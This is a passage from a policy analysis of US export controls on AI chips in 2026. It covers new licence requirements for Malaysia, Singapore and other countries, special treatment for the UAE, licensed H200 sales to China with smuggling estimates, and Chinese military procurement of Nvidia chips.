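BIS decides each application case by case. According to the National Law Review, it considers the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A university can't change its country's customs law, even if it can show that its research is harmless. The difference between countries could be large. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* reports that Singapore and Malaysia have laws on strategic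 exports, Thailand has not fully put its framework into effect, and Indonesia relies on scattered customs and trade laws.

The new standard is also less favourable than the presumption of approval that most of the countries added in 2023 still have, according to A&O Shearman. A bank in Singapore has to justify its application for a licence that a bank in Hanoi can expect to receive. This makes the outcome of applications from Singapore harder to predict, though BIS may not refuse many of them.

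Companies headquartered in the United States, and foreign companies with an American ultimate parent, don't need the licence if the exporter reports each month's shipments to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report must list everyone in the transaction and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. This would give BIS a running record of where American-owned companies put their chips, which it has lacked for other companies.

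The exception covers only the new country licence. An American cloud company in Johor still has to observe the 12 million TPP limit on serving Chinese customers.

Chips already in transit when BIS published the rule also had 30 days to arrive without a new licence. A server on a ship to Malaysia on 19 November had until 19 December, but one still in a factory in Taiwan needed a new licence.

### Three buyers in Malaysia

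Suppose a national university in Malaysia wants 64 H100s to train a language model in Malay. Their combined TPP is about 1.01 million, less than 4% of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let the university import in a year without a licence. The supplier now has to apply for a licence and wait for a decision.

The wait could easily be longer than the work. If the model has 8 billion parameters and the university trains it on a trillion word-pieces, the usual rule of six operations per parameter gives

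6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion = 4.8 × 10²² operations

64 H100s running at 40% of their full speed would finish this training in about 22 days. A three-month wait for the licence would last about four times as long.

A local cloud company that orders 2,000 H100s needs a licence too, even if all its customers are Malaysian. If it could rent out each chip for $3 an hour and keep the chips busy 70% of the time, a three-month delay would cost it about $9 million in revenue, even if BIS eventually approved the application. An American-owned competitor in the same country could order the same chips for the same kind of customers and would only have to make sure that the exporter filed the monthly report.

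The university could also rent the 64 chips it needs from that American competitor without a licence, and start as soon as they were available. At $3 an hour per chip, the 22-day training run would cost about $100,000. Buying the chips at $30,000 each would cost $1.9 million before electricity and staff. At these assumed prices, renting is cheaper until the university has used each chip for 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months of continuous use. The controls therefore cost a university little if it trains models occasionally, but cost more for a laboratory that would keep its own chips busy for years.

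| Buyer | AI Diffusion Rule, if BIS had enforced it | May 2025 to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University buys 64 H100s | No licence, because the order is small | No licence | Licence, decided case by case |
| Local cloud company buys 2,000 H100s | Licence counted against the national cap, or special status | No licence | Licence, decided case by case |
| University rents 64 H100s from an American cloud company | No licence for the university, though the cloud company needed permission for its chips | No licence | No licence, but exporters report the cloud company's chip purchases monthly |

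Renting also leaves the university dependent on American policy. If President Trump restricts data centres that American companies run abroad, as he has talked of doing, researchers who can't easily buy chips could also lose the ability to rent them.

Second-hand chips raise a similar problem. If a Malaysian data centre loses its Chinese tenant and sells a few servers to the university, the sale counts as a transfer within Malaysia and needs a licence, although renting the same servers to the university doesn't.

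### Is there a licence for the United Arab Emirates?

Chips sent to the UAE have needed a licence since the October 2023 rule, which, according to Mondaq, also covered Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Oman and Bahrain. Holland & Knight include the UAE among the countries with a new licence requirement, but in practice the requirement isn't new.

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE to a more favoured group of countries. This would normally have ended the licence requirement, but BIS kept it for most buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) explains that, for the most powerful chips, BIS relied on a worldwide requirement that was still in the regulations and promised to go on enforcing it for the UAE. In November BIS replaced the worldwide requirement with a list of countries, so it had to list the UAE by name. That probably explains why Holland & Knight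 describe the requirement as new.

BIS presumes it will approve applications for the UAE, and several kinds of buyer don't need to apply at all:

- **Government agencies**, including the armed forces. State-owned companies are not included, and neither are organisations that merely receive a government contract or grant.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries:** Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
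- **The Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42**, until 6 April 2027. After that they must have become "U.S. companies" or have applied to keep their approval.

Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) explains that the final recipient and all end users must have approval, but an approved buyer can use a distributor that doesn't. Other UAE companies can apply to join the approved list, and BIS is supposed to review their requests within 30 days.

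Even with approval, a company must follow BIS's separate rules on end uses and end users, which now include the limit on renting to Chinese companies. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) warns that headlines about broad new access may overstate the benefit for some companies.

An Emirati researcher's access to H100s depends on their employer. A government ministry can buy them freely, but a private hospital in Dubai needs a licence or a place on the list. A public university would first have to check whether BIS regards it as a government agency, since receiving a government grant doesn't make it one. It could also rent computing power from an approved company, such as Microsoft.

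The UAE's treatment suggests what a government can negotiate. BIS's reasons for it included the country's export controls, its military cooperation with the United States and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment there. Few of the five newly listed countries can offer anything comparable.

### Halted shipments and delayed loans

The first measurable effect came from Nvidia, not from BIS refusing a licence. In late November 2026, Nvidia told companies that build servers with its chips to stop shipping them to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a *Financial Times* report that CNA carried as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Dell and Super Micro passed the message to their customers. Three people with knowledge of the matter described the halt, but it was unclear whether it was temporary. Nvidia declined to comment.

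The halt may have been only a precaution while Nvidia worked out how to comply, but a customer waiting for a server loses the same amount of time either way. An executive at a cloud provider in the region complained, "There’s this new rule but no guidance on execution."

The report did not list Brazil among the countries affected. Brazil's inclusion in the five is also the hardest to explain from public evidence, because the large diversion cases ran through South-east Asia or started in American warehouses. Brazilian universities face the same licence requirement as Malaysian ones, although Brazil has not had the data-centre boom that drew BIS's attention to Malaysia.

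Nobody knows yet how long licences for the five countries will take. Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, told CNA that he expected "delays of months" for new projects. He thought uncertainty was the bigger problem in the short term, because lenders won't release money until borrowers can say when the chips will arrive. Some data-centre deals in Malaysia were already on hold for this reason before the rule came out.

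Official estimates of the burden leave out most of it. When BIS eased the UAE rules in July, it expected to receive about 50 fewer applications a year, saving applicants 25 hours and $950 in total, or half an hour and $19 per application. The estimate covers filling in the form, but not the months a laboratory might wait for an answer or the interest on a half-empty data centre.

Nvidia's sales figures can also make the effect look larger than it is. The company booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72% more than the year before. But Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most of the advanced chips recorded as Singapore sales go straight to their final destinations elsewhere. Statistics from 2025 put the share used in the country at only 1%, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. The subsidiary also records some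 of Nvidia's sales to Taiwan and China. A halt on shipments to Singapore therefore threatens only a small part of the $104 billion, though it could still stop a Singaporean hospital from getting its servers.

### Chinese tenants and local research

Much of the investment at risk depended on Chinese demand. Aolani, a Singapore-based cloud company, planned to lease computing power to ByteDance. Two people told the *Financial Times* that after the rule came out, some of the bankers who had agreed to finance the project stopped issuing about $500 million in credit, and that ByteDance may drop the deal. At the price of the servers in the Super Micro case, $500 million would buy about 28,000 H100-equivalents.

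Larger sums are at stake across the region. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. In the first three quarters of 2025, UN Trade and Development counted $9 billion of such investment in Thailand and $4 billion in Malaysia, according to CNA. Natixis estimates that 32% of the region's operating capacity has links to China, which suggests that much of the investment doesn't depend on Chinese tenants, although the share linked to China is probably higher among the newest AI data centres.

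Analysts expect Malaysia to lose the most, because it has gained the most from the data-centre building boom. Lim Siew Khee, an analyst at the brokerage CGS International, expects companies to spend less on AI projects into 2027, particularly in Malaysia and Thailand. But she thinks ordinary business computing, national AI projects and the domestic shift to digital services should sustain other data-centre investment, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*.

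A smaller data-centre boom would bring Malaysia less construction work, rent and tax revenue, but it would not necessarily leave Malaysian researchers with fewer chips. A building leased to ByteDance was never available to them. If ByteDance left, the chips inside could not be moved freely out of Malaysia. The owner would have to find new tenants and might lower its prices. The 64 chips in the university example are less than 0.01% of the 700,000 H100-equivalents added in Johor and Batam, so even a small surplus could supply many universities.

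This benefit isn't certain. If the owner keeps its Chinese tenants under a licence or the exemption for recommender systems, there will be no surplus. If the owner goes bankrupt, the servers may sit idle while creditors argue over them. Large clusters may also be awkward to divide among small customers who need help with their software.

The country licence harms local research more directly. Hendrichs named telecommunications companies, research institutes and national AI projects among those that will suffer, because they want to own their chips. Several governments in the region support language models for languages that American companies have served less well. Singapore's SEA-LION models, for example, cover languages including Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. The controls on Chinese tenants would barely affect a project like this, since it doesn't need those tenants, but it needs a licence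 to buy its own new chips.

Such a project can still go ahead on rented chips. Hendrichs said companies in the region can keep using AI through American cloud providers, so the rule shouldn't stop adoption. But he told CNA that it damages the region's ambition to host the computing itself.

That ambition has practical as well as political reasons. A health ministry may want to keep patient records on machines it owns. An American company's data centre in Kuala Lumpur would keep Malaysian records in the country, but the ministry wouldn't own the machines. A university may want its engineers to learn how to run a large cluster. Researchers who study the hardware itself, for example to develop new ways of connecting chips, may find that a cloud provider won't let them change enough of it.

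The country licence therefore strengthens American cloud companies in these markets and weakens local ones. BIS can defend this on security grounds, because it can inspect and punish an American company much more easily than a Malaysian one. But the licence also puts local cloud companies with no Chinese customers at a disadvantage.

### How governments have responded

Singapore has tried to secure its own users' access to American technology. On 17 November, the day after BIS announced the rule, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS. They agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued "trusted access".

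Wong said Singapore could manage the loss of some transhipment trade and was more concerned about the chips local companies and data centres use. He offered to help American officials check those chips, and said, "We know exactly how they are deployed within data centres in Singapore itself." If that is true, Singapore has a strong case for special treatment, because that knowledge would address BIS's main worry. Malaysia's trade minister, who had said his government did not know who was importing chips, could not make the same offer. He told data-centre operators to comply with the new rule.

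Some experts think the pressure will benefit the region. Maria Monica Wihardja, a fellow at the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, called the rule "a good wake-up call" that could make South-east Asia more attractive to investors. On this view, Indonesia would pass a proper export-control law, Thailand would put its own framework into effect, and BIS would grant licences more readily. Investors would then worry less about a sudden ban or a scandal involving their tenants. Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading company eToro, made a similar argument about Singapore.

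The argument is sensible, and BIS says it will consider each country's export controls when it decides on licenses. But the evidence so far is mixed. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025, and Mondaq's 2025 article said that this strengthened its position as a trusted hub. BIS still put Malaysia on the list sixteen months after the requirement began.

Malaysia's permit system had serious gaps, so a stricter one might still have persuaded Washington to ease its controls. Washington did ease them for the UAE, which has a working system of strategic trade controls and hosts a BIS export control officer. The UAE's money and military cooperation probably helped too, and nobody can say how much of the easing was due to better oversight. A country like Thailand would have to reform its laws without knowing whether Washington would reward it.

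Stricter oversight would also cost local companies money. They would need staff to check who owns each customer, and a small cloud company has fewer customers than Amazon over which to spread that cost. The expense may be worthwhile if it brings licences quickly, but if licences still take months, the company bears both the expense and the delay.

### The order on Anthropic's models

Researchers abroad can lose access to American AI models as well as chips. In 2026 a US licence order temporarily cut foreign users off from two models made by Anthropic, the company behind Claude.

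Unlike the chip rules, this control applied to finished AI tools. A university can keep using H100s it received before November 2026, but it can immediately lose access to a model it uses over the internet, because it has no copy of its own. A biologist who relied on one of the two models to write analysis software would have had to switch to another model and check whether its results were as good.

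Renting American chips doesn't protect against this either, because the researcher still needs the model. A small company in Jakarta that builds on a paid American model may never buy an AI chip, so the chip licence would barely affect it. But it could lose its main product if an order like this one lasted. In November BIS removed its control on exporting model parameters, but that doesn't guarantee access to models that companies offer only as a service.

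Open-weight models offer protection against losing access, since a user who has downloaded one can keep running it. But many of the best are Chinese, and their future in foreign markets is also uncertain. Charu Chanana, a strategist at the Danish investment bank Saxo, told The Straits Times that Chinese developers increasingly worry that Washington could restrict their open models on national security grounds. She said such restrictions could raise the cost of adopting AI for businesses worldwide, including American ones that use cheaper Chinese models for programming and routine tasks.

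## What happens when sales to China are allowed again?

The United States has reopened direct sales of AI chips to China twice, for Nvidia's H20 in July 2025 and for the much faster H200 in December 2025. Few chips reached Chinese data centres either time, largely because Beijing discouraged or held up the purchases. The effects of large legal sales are therefore still unknown, though the two attempts provide some evidence on the arguments for and against them.

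### The H20 and the 15% payment

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Three months later officials promised to grant the licences, and AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, received a similar assurance for its MI308. The reversal was part of a trade truce in which China agreed to sell more rare-earth minerals. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restriction "a negotiating chip", although he had earlier denied any such exchange.

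In August the administration said it would take 15% of the proceeds. Later that month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had published no regulation to put this into effect. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia estimated it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the next quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved.

Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20 chips, at most 2.5% of that estimate. Chinese regulators had questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call attributes the missing orders to geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China.

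### The conditions on the H200

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD could sell the comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25% payment to the US government. The BIS rule implementing this took effect on 15 January 2026. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and the MI325X about 20,900, so both qualify. Nvidia's Blackwell B200, at about 36,000, does not.

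BIS reviews an application case by case only if it meets several conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security and lawyers' summaries of the rule give the main ones:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the exporter certifies that US supply is sufficient.
- Making chips for China will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
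- Shipments to China and Macau do not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to US customers for use at home.
- The Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter provides safeguards on remote access.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips' performance and security.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) points out that BIS still applies a presumption of denial to applications to send the same chip to China from another country. A licensed H200 therefore has to travel from the factory in Taiwan to the United States before it goes to China.

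This detour also lets the government collect its 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the administration put a tariff on imports of chips in the same performance range, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports. Nvidia pays the tariff when the chips enter the country for testing.

### What BIS approved

Congress published the licence figures in November 2026. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, gives the exact number as 879,868 between December 2025 and May 2026. The table combines Mathur's figures with those in *House Drops Nvidia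 AI Chip License Records* (2026), by the conservative news site RedState.

| Buyer | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | Since January 2025 |
| ByteDance | About 150,000 | Not reported |
| Didi, a ride-hailing company | 99,780 | Not reported |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Since June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Since June 2026 |
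| BYD, a car maker | 4,000 | Since June 2026 |
| Others | About 358,000 | Not reported |

Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) and Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), which quotes him. That percentage is correct for November, but when BIS approved the sales, Tencent was the only one of the four companies on the list, and its share was 17%. The Pentagon's list is separate from the Entity List and does not itself ban chip sales.

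The approvals look enormous beside the limit on rented computing. If all the chips were H200s, their combined score would be

879,868 × 15,840 ≈ 13.9 billion TPP

which is about 1,160 times the 12 million TPP at which a foreign data centre needs a licence to serve Chinese companies. Since some of the chips are MI325Xs, the true multiple is higher.

US policy is less contradictory than this comparison suggests. The limit applies to each data centre, and exceeding it requires applying for a licence, as the H200 buyers' suppliers also had to do. Still, Tencent's 75,000 Nvidia chips alone come to 99 times the limit. The best argument for treating rented chips more strictly is that they may be Blackwells, which Chinese companies can't legally import.

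### What reached China

The committee's records, which run to 11 May 2026, list the approved orders as "not shipped". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China of its Hopper chips, which include the H200, for the quarter ending 25 October.

Most of the H200s seem to have stopped at Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 were in storage there in early November (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, Reuters via CNA). Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, but several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips, and small numbers had entered the mainland through intermediaries.

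The $2.4 billion is hard to reconcile with the stockpile of 600,000 chips. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stored chips as Chinese sales, or Reuters' sources overstated the size of the stockpile. The estimate of 80,000 fits better with several companies having received 10,000 each.

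In July 2026 The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could seek permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. They might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and they wanted the companies to use Chinese chips first for inference. Beijing seems to want its best developers to have enough H200s to stay competitive without Huawei losing its customers.

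On 17 November Kress, then interim chief executive in place of Jensen Huang, said Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China, but gave no reason. China had already largely refused delivery, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Huang has since returned as chief executive, but there are no reports that shipments have resumed.

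### Civilian buyers and Nvidia's software

Supporters say the sales serve ordinary commerce and keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The list of buyers partly supports the first claim. Tencent, ByteDance and Didi make most of their money from consumers, and BYD builds cars.

Even 10,000 H200s would help a company like this. They would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, each with enough memory to hold DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which doesn't fit on a server with eight H20s. But if the companies use their H200s for training, as Beijing wants, users will benefit mainly from better models later rather than faster answers now. Hospitals and universities would gain only if they could buy chips themselves or rent them from the large companies. One university's procurement result from October 2026 lists two H200s at 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200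 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026).

The second claim is that Chinese engineers who work with Nvidia's chips will keep writing programs for Nvidia's software. But the United States can't make Beijing allow the chips in. A government that fears dependence on American technology has good reason to limit imports of anything Washington sells to create that dependence.

Chinese companies still want Nvidia hardware. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to CNA. That is almost 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the October quarter, although the orders may not all be filled. The demand suggests that Nvidia could keep many Chinese developers on its software by selling them weaker chips.

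### Did smuggling fall?

Licensed sales of the H200 do not appear to have reduced smuggling by the autumn of 2026. The unofficial price in mainland China for a server with eight H200s roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), one person told Reuters. Licensed sales ought to reduce smuggling and lower that price, because a Chinese company that can buy an H200 legally has less reason to buy a smuggled one.

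That is about $112,000 per chip, nearly four times the assumed official price, so smuggling one had become more profitable. The price doesn't show how many chips smugglers moved, because better enforcement could have reduced the supply and pushed prices up, or demand could have grown faster than both legal and smuggled supply. The figure is also a seller's quote, which a buyer may never have paid.

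Legal sales of the H20, a much weaker chip, did not end smuggling. Nvidia sold large numbers of H20s in China in 2024, yet Epoch AI's estimates imply that smugglers brought in roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents that year. The estimates imply about 480,000 for 2025, when a licence requirement blocked H20 sales for much of the year. Some of the increase may have come from buyers who couldn't get H20s, but Blackwells also became available in 2025 and demand was growing everywhere.

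The H200 would be a closer substitute for many of the smuggled chips, though not for Blackwells. Sellers in China were quoting more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server, over three times the price of a server with H200s. Even unlimited H200 sales would therefore do little to reduce the smuggling of Blackwells, which made up perhaps half of the trade in 2025.

Licences can also create new opportunities for diversion if BIS approves the wrong buyer. In April 2026, Nvidia applied to sell 40,800 H200s to the Hong Kong subsidiary of Century Litong. According to a New York Times investigation relayed by RedState, Century Litong was one of the few sources able to supply Nvidia chips to China on a vast scale after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. A sister of the former Megaspeed executive under investigation reportedly owns a significant stake in Century Litong. The application doesn't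 prove wrongdoing, and RedState does not report that BIS approved it. But according to the committee, the risk of diversion was rated "low" in every Nvidia and AMD application in the records, so the rating can't have helped BIS tell a safe buyer from a risky one.

### How much of the US lead would the sales cost?

Opponents of the sales say the chips could help China's armed forces and narrow the American lead in AI. The military objection depends on who would use the chips and for what, and the Pentagon's list of companies is only a starting point for finding that out.

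The effect on the lead is easier to estimate. According to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026), the administration argues that the chips it allows are generations behind the latest ones. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's Rubin, but it is far better than the H20. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate that the policy change cuts the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Those ratios match the TPP of Nvidia's B300, about 56,000, divided by the TPP of the H20 and of the H200.

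A comparison of single chips leaves out how many of them China gets. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, made this point in a letter about the H200 decision, arguing that "aggregate computing power" would drive progress (quoted in The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*). If all 880,000 approved chips arrived and each counted as one H100, China's estimated 4.6 million H100-equivalents would rise to about 5.5 million. With computing power growing fourfold a year, as in the earlier rough calculation of China's delay, the time gained would be

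ln(5.48 ÷ 4.6) ÷ ln 4 ≈ 0.13 years

or six to seven weeks. All 3.4 million chips that companies asked to sell would gain China nearly five months. Both figures are illustrative, and 4.6 million may already include some H200s.

Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, went much further in January 2026, saying that if Nvidia's chips "were sold freely" to the Chinese Communist Party, it would "likely overtake us", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). By this reference's estimates, China would need about 23 million more H100-equivalents to match the US total of 28 million. That is nearly seven times the number companies applied to sell, so the approved sales are far smaller than those in the situation Mast describes.

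The chips could make a large difference to a single developer, though. Running at 40% of full speed, 75,000 H200s could do the computation for DeepSeek V4-Pro's pretraining in about four days. Coordinating so many chips would lengthen the run, but Alibaba's approved order would clearly have been large enough for frontier training.

After the H20 reversal in July 2025, Moolenaar proposed that BIS set a different limit, just above the performance of the best chip China can make in quantity, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. If Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the performance of an H100, the H200 would be well over that limit. American companies could still compete with Huawei, but their chips would add less to what Chinese developers could do without them.

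### Do sales to China leave other buyers short?

Making AI chips requires advanced factory capacity and high-bandwidth memory, both of which have been scarce. If Nvidia can sell every chip its suppliers can make, each chip sent to China leaves one fewer for buyers elsewhere. This could hurt an American university or a hospital in Brazil as much as a large cloud company. The January rule addresses this risk by requiring the exporter to certify that US supply is sufficient.

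Nvidia's statements support the scarcity argument. In November 2025 it said its cloud customers were sold out and that memory and factory capacity were among the constraints. A year later its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity had reached $390 billion, up from $119 billion two quarters before. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that the latest increase came mainly from long-term memory contracts.

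The H200 competes for parts more closely with Blackwell than with Rubin. It uses an older manufacturing process and an older kind of memory than Rubin, so cancelling an H200 doesn't free the parts for a Rubin chip. Blackwell uses a process similar to the H200's and the same generation of memory.

The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are the clearest waste, because nobody in China or elsewhere can use them while they sit in storage. At 141 GB each, they contain about 85 million GB of high-bandwidth memory, about as much as 440,000 Blackwell B200s with 192 GB each.

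The 50% cap only partly protects American buyers. If Nvidia ships 400,000 H200s to US customers, it can send 200,000 to China, even if a laboratory in Ohio is still waiting for its order. As American buyers move to newer chips and buy fewer H200s, the number Nvidia can export to China also falls. The cap and the required certificates don't protect buyers in third countries, because both deal only with supply in the United States.

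### What refusing sales costs American companies

Nvidia's largest immediate loss came from the April 2025 licence requirement, because it had already made or ordered H20s for Chinese customers. It expected to write off $5.5 billion, but recorded a charge of $4.5 billion that quarter. It also couldn't ship a further $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and it forecast about $8 billion in lost sales for the next one. AMD estimated that the restriction on its MI308 could cost it around $800 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China*.

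Nvidia recovered part of the write-down the next quarter by selling about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China, according to AlphaStreet's transcript of its August 2025 earnings call. It could not sell all of them this way, because a buyer who can get an H200 has little reason to buy an H20.

By late 2026 China mattered much less to Nvidia's revenue. The $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales was 2% of its $115.8 billion revenue in the October quarter, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026). Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion a year, The Korea Times reports. That is about 11% of Nvidia's annual revenue at the October quarter's rate, but Nvidia would have to share the market with Huawei even if both governments allowed free trade.

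The new limit on rented computing could cost more: the investment bank Jefferies forecast that it might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Kress, who was reassuring investors and had reason to be optimistic, replied that demand for Nvidia's newest chips so far exceeded supply that the rule would not affect total revenue. If she is right, refusing Chinese customers costs Nvidia little, and serving them leaves others with fewer chips. Nvidia therefore can't easily claim both that the controls cause it a large loss and that its other customers face no shortage.

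Nvidia's research budget doesn't appear to depend on China either, although the company told investors in 2025 that every licensed sale would benefit the US economy and American leadership. According to its results for the quarter to July 2026, adjusted operating expenses, which include research and development, were $8.2 billion, 54% more than a year earlier. Adjusted profit was $54 billion, over six times those expenses, so Nvidia can pay for more research without Chinese sales. This could change if the AI boom slows and Nvidia has chips it can't sell elsewhere.

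Smaller suppliers may not have other customers waiting to buy. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had placed under export controls with other American firms. Around the announcements, the affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% relative to what the wider market's movements would predict, a combined loss of about $130 billion in market value. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell, and the study found no sign that they replaced the lost Chinese business with customers elsewhere.

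The study covers controls on particular Chinese companies across many industries, mostly before the AI boom, so its percentages don't apply to Nvidia. Share prices also reflect what investors expect at the time, and Nvidia's later growth shows how wrong those expectations can be. The results are more relevant to a firm that makes a specialised component for Chinese servers. If its customer loses access to American technology, that firm may have to cut staff even while Nvidia reports record sales.

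## Could the controls spare civilian users and still work?

A hospital can use an H100 to train a model that finds tumours in scans, and a navy can use the same chip to train one that finds ships in satellite images. The images differ, but both kinds reach the chip as grids of numbers, and the computation is nearly identical. BIS therefore can't protect civilian work by exempting a type of chip. It has to judge the buyer, quantity, location or use, and a dishonest buyer can misstate any of these more easily than a chip's TPP.

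### What the Chinese military tries to buy

Most of the public evidence comes from procurement notices, in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) invites companies to bid for work. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to detect American ships and submarines, support targeting, make deepfakes and control more than 80 aircraft at once. Most budgets were small and deadlines were often three to six months away, which suggests experiments rather than finished weapons. The paper covers no classified notices.

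For *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 named a particular AI chip. The A100 appeared in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, in 17. Some of the A100 records may predate the October 2022 controls. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* points out that the records don't show whether the chips reached the military.

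Some of the buyers were operational units, including a cyber unit that required its servers to run a well-known password-cracking program. The largest contract, for a computing cluster at the National University of Defense Technology, was worth about $55 million, or about 0.5% of what Tencent invested in the September quarter of 2026. WireScreen also found failed tenders and supplier shortages, so the controls have made buying harder for the military without stopping it.

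The PLA also benefits indirectly, by using models that civilian companies trained on American chips. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, found notices in which the PLA sought DeepSeek's models to help control groups of unmanned vehicles, practise cyber attacks and produce propaganda. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics using two Chinese language models. One was "DeepSeek-70B", probably the version DeepSeek built on Llama, whose parameters the American company Meta had published. Stricter chip controls on DeepSeek would not have stopped the laboratory from getting Llama.

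Nvidia's spokesperson told The Wire China that it was "silly" to suggest the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", because China has more than enough chips of its own for military work. But the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found in its November 2026 annual report that the PLA was seeking Nvidia chips for AI-enabled weapons while Chinese processors still lagged, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). The notices are for far more than a few dozen chips, but many require Chinese technology, and McFaul and Bresnick say they can't assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips.

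All these studies began with military buyers, so they can't show what share of China's civilian users pass anything on to the armed forces. They do justify distrusting Chinese resellers. They also justify treating a developer of leading models as a possible military supplier, because the PLA can download whatever that developer publishes. They give much less reason to treat a children's hospital like a weapons laboratory, since a model that reads chest X-rays is of little use to an army.

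Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an is a harder case. It does research on missiles and military aircraft and has been on the Entity List since 2001. The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* reports that the university's management school bought two H200s from a local company in October 2026. CNA's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* reports that the university's cybersecurity school had bought two more in September. The management school may only want to forecast sales, but a missile researcher could use the same server, and an American official could not tell from the purchase record who was using it.

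### Exempting small orders

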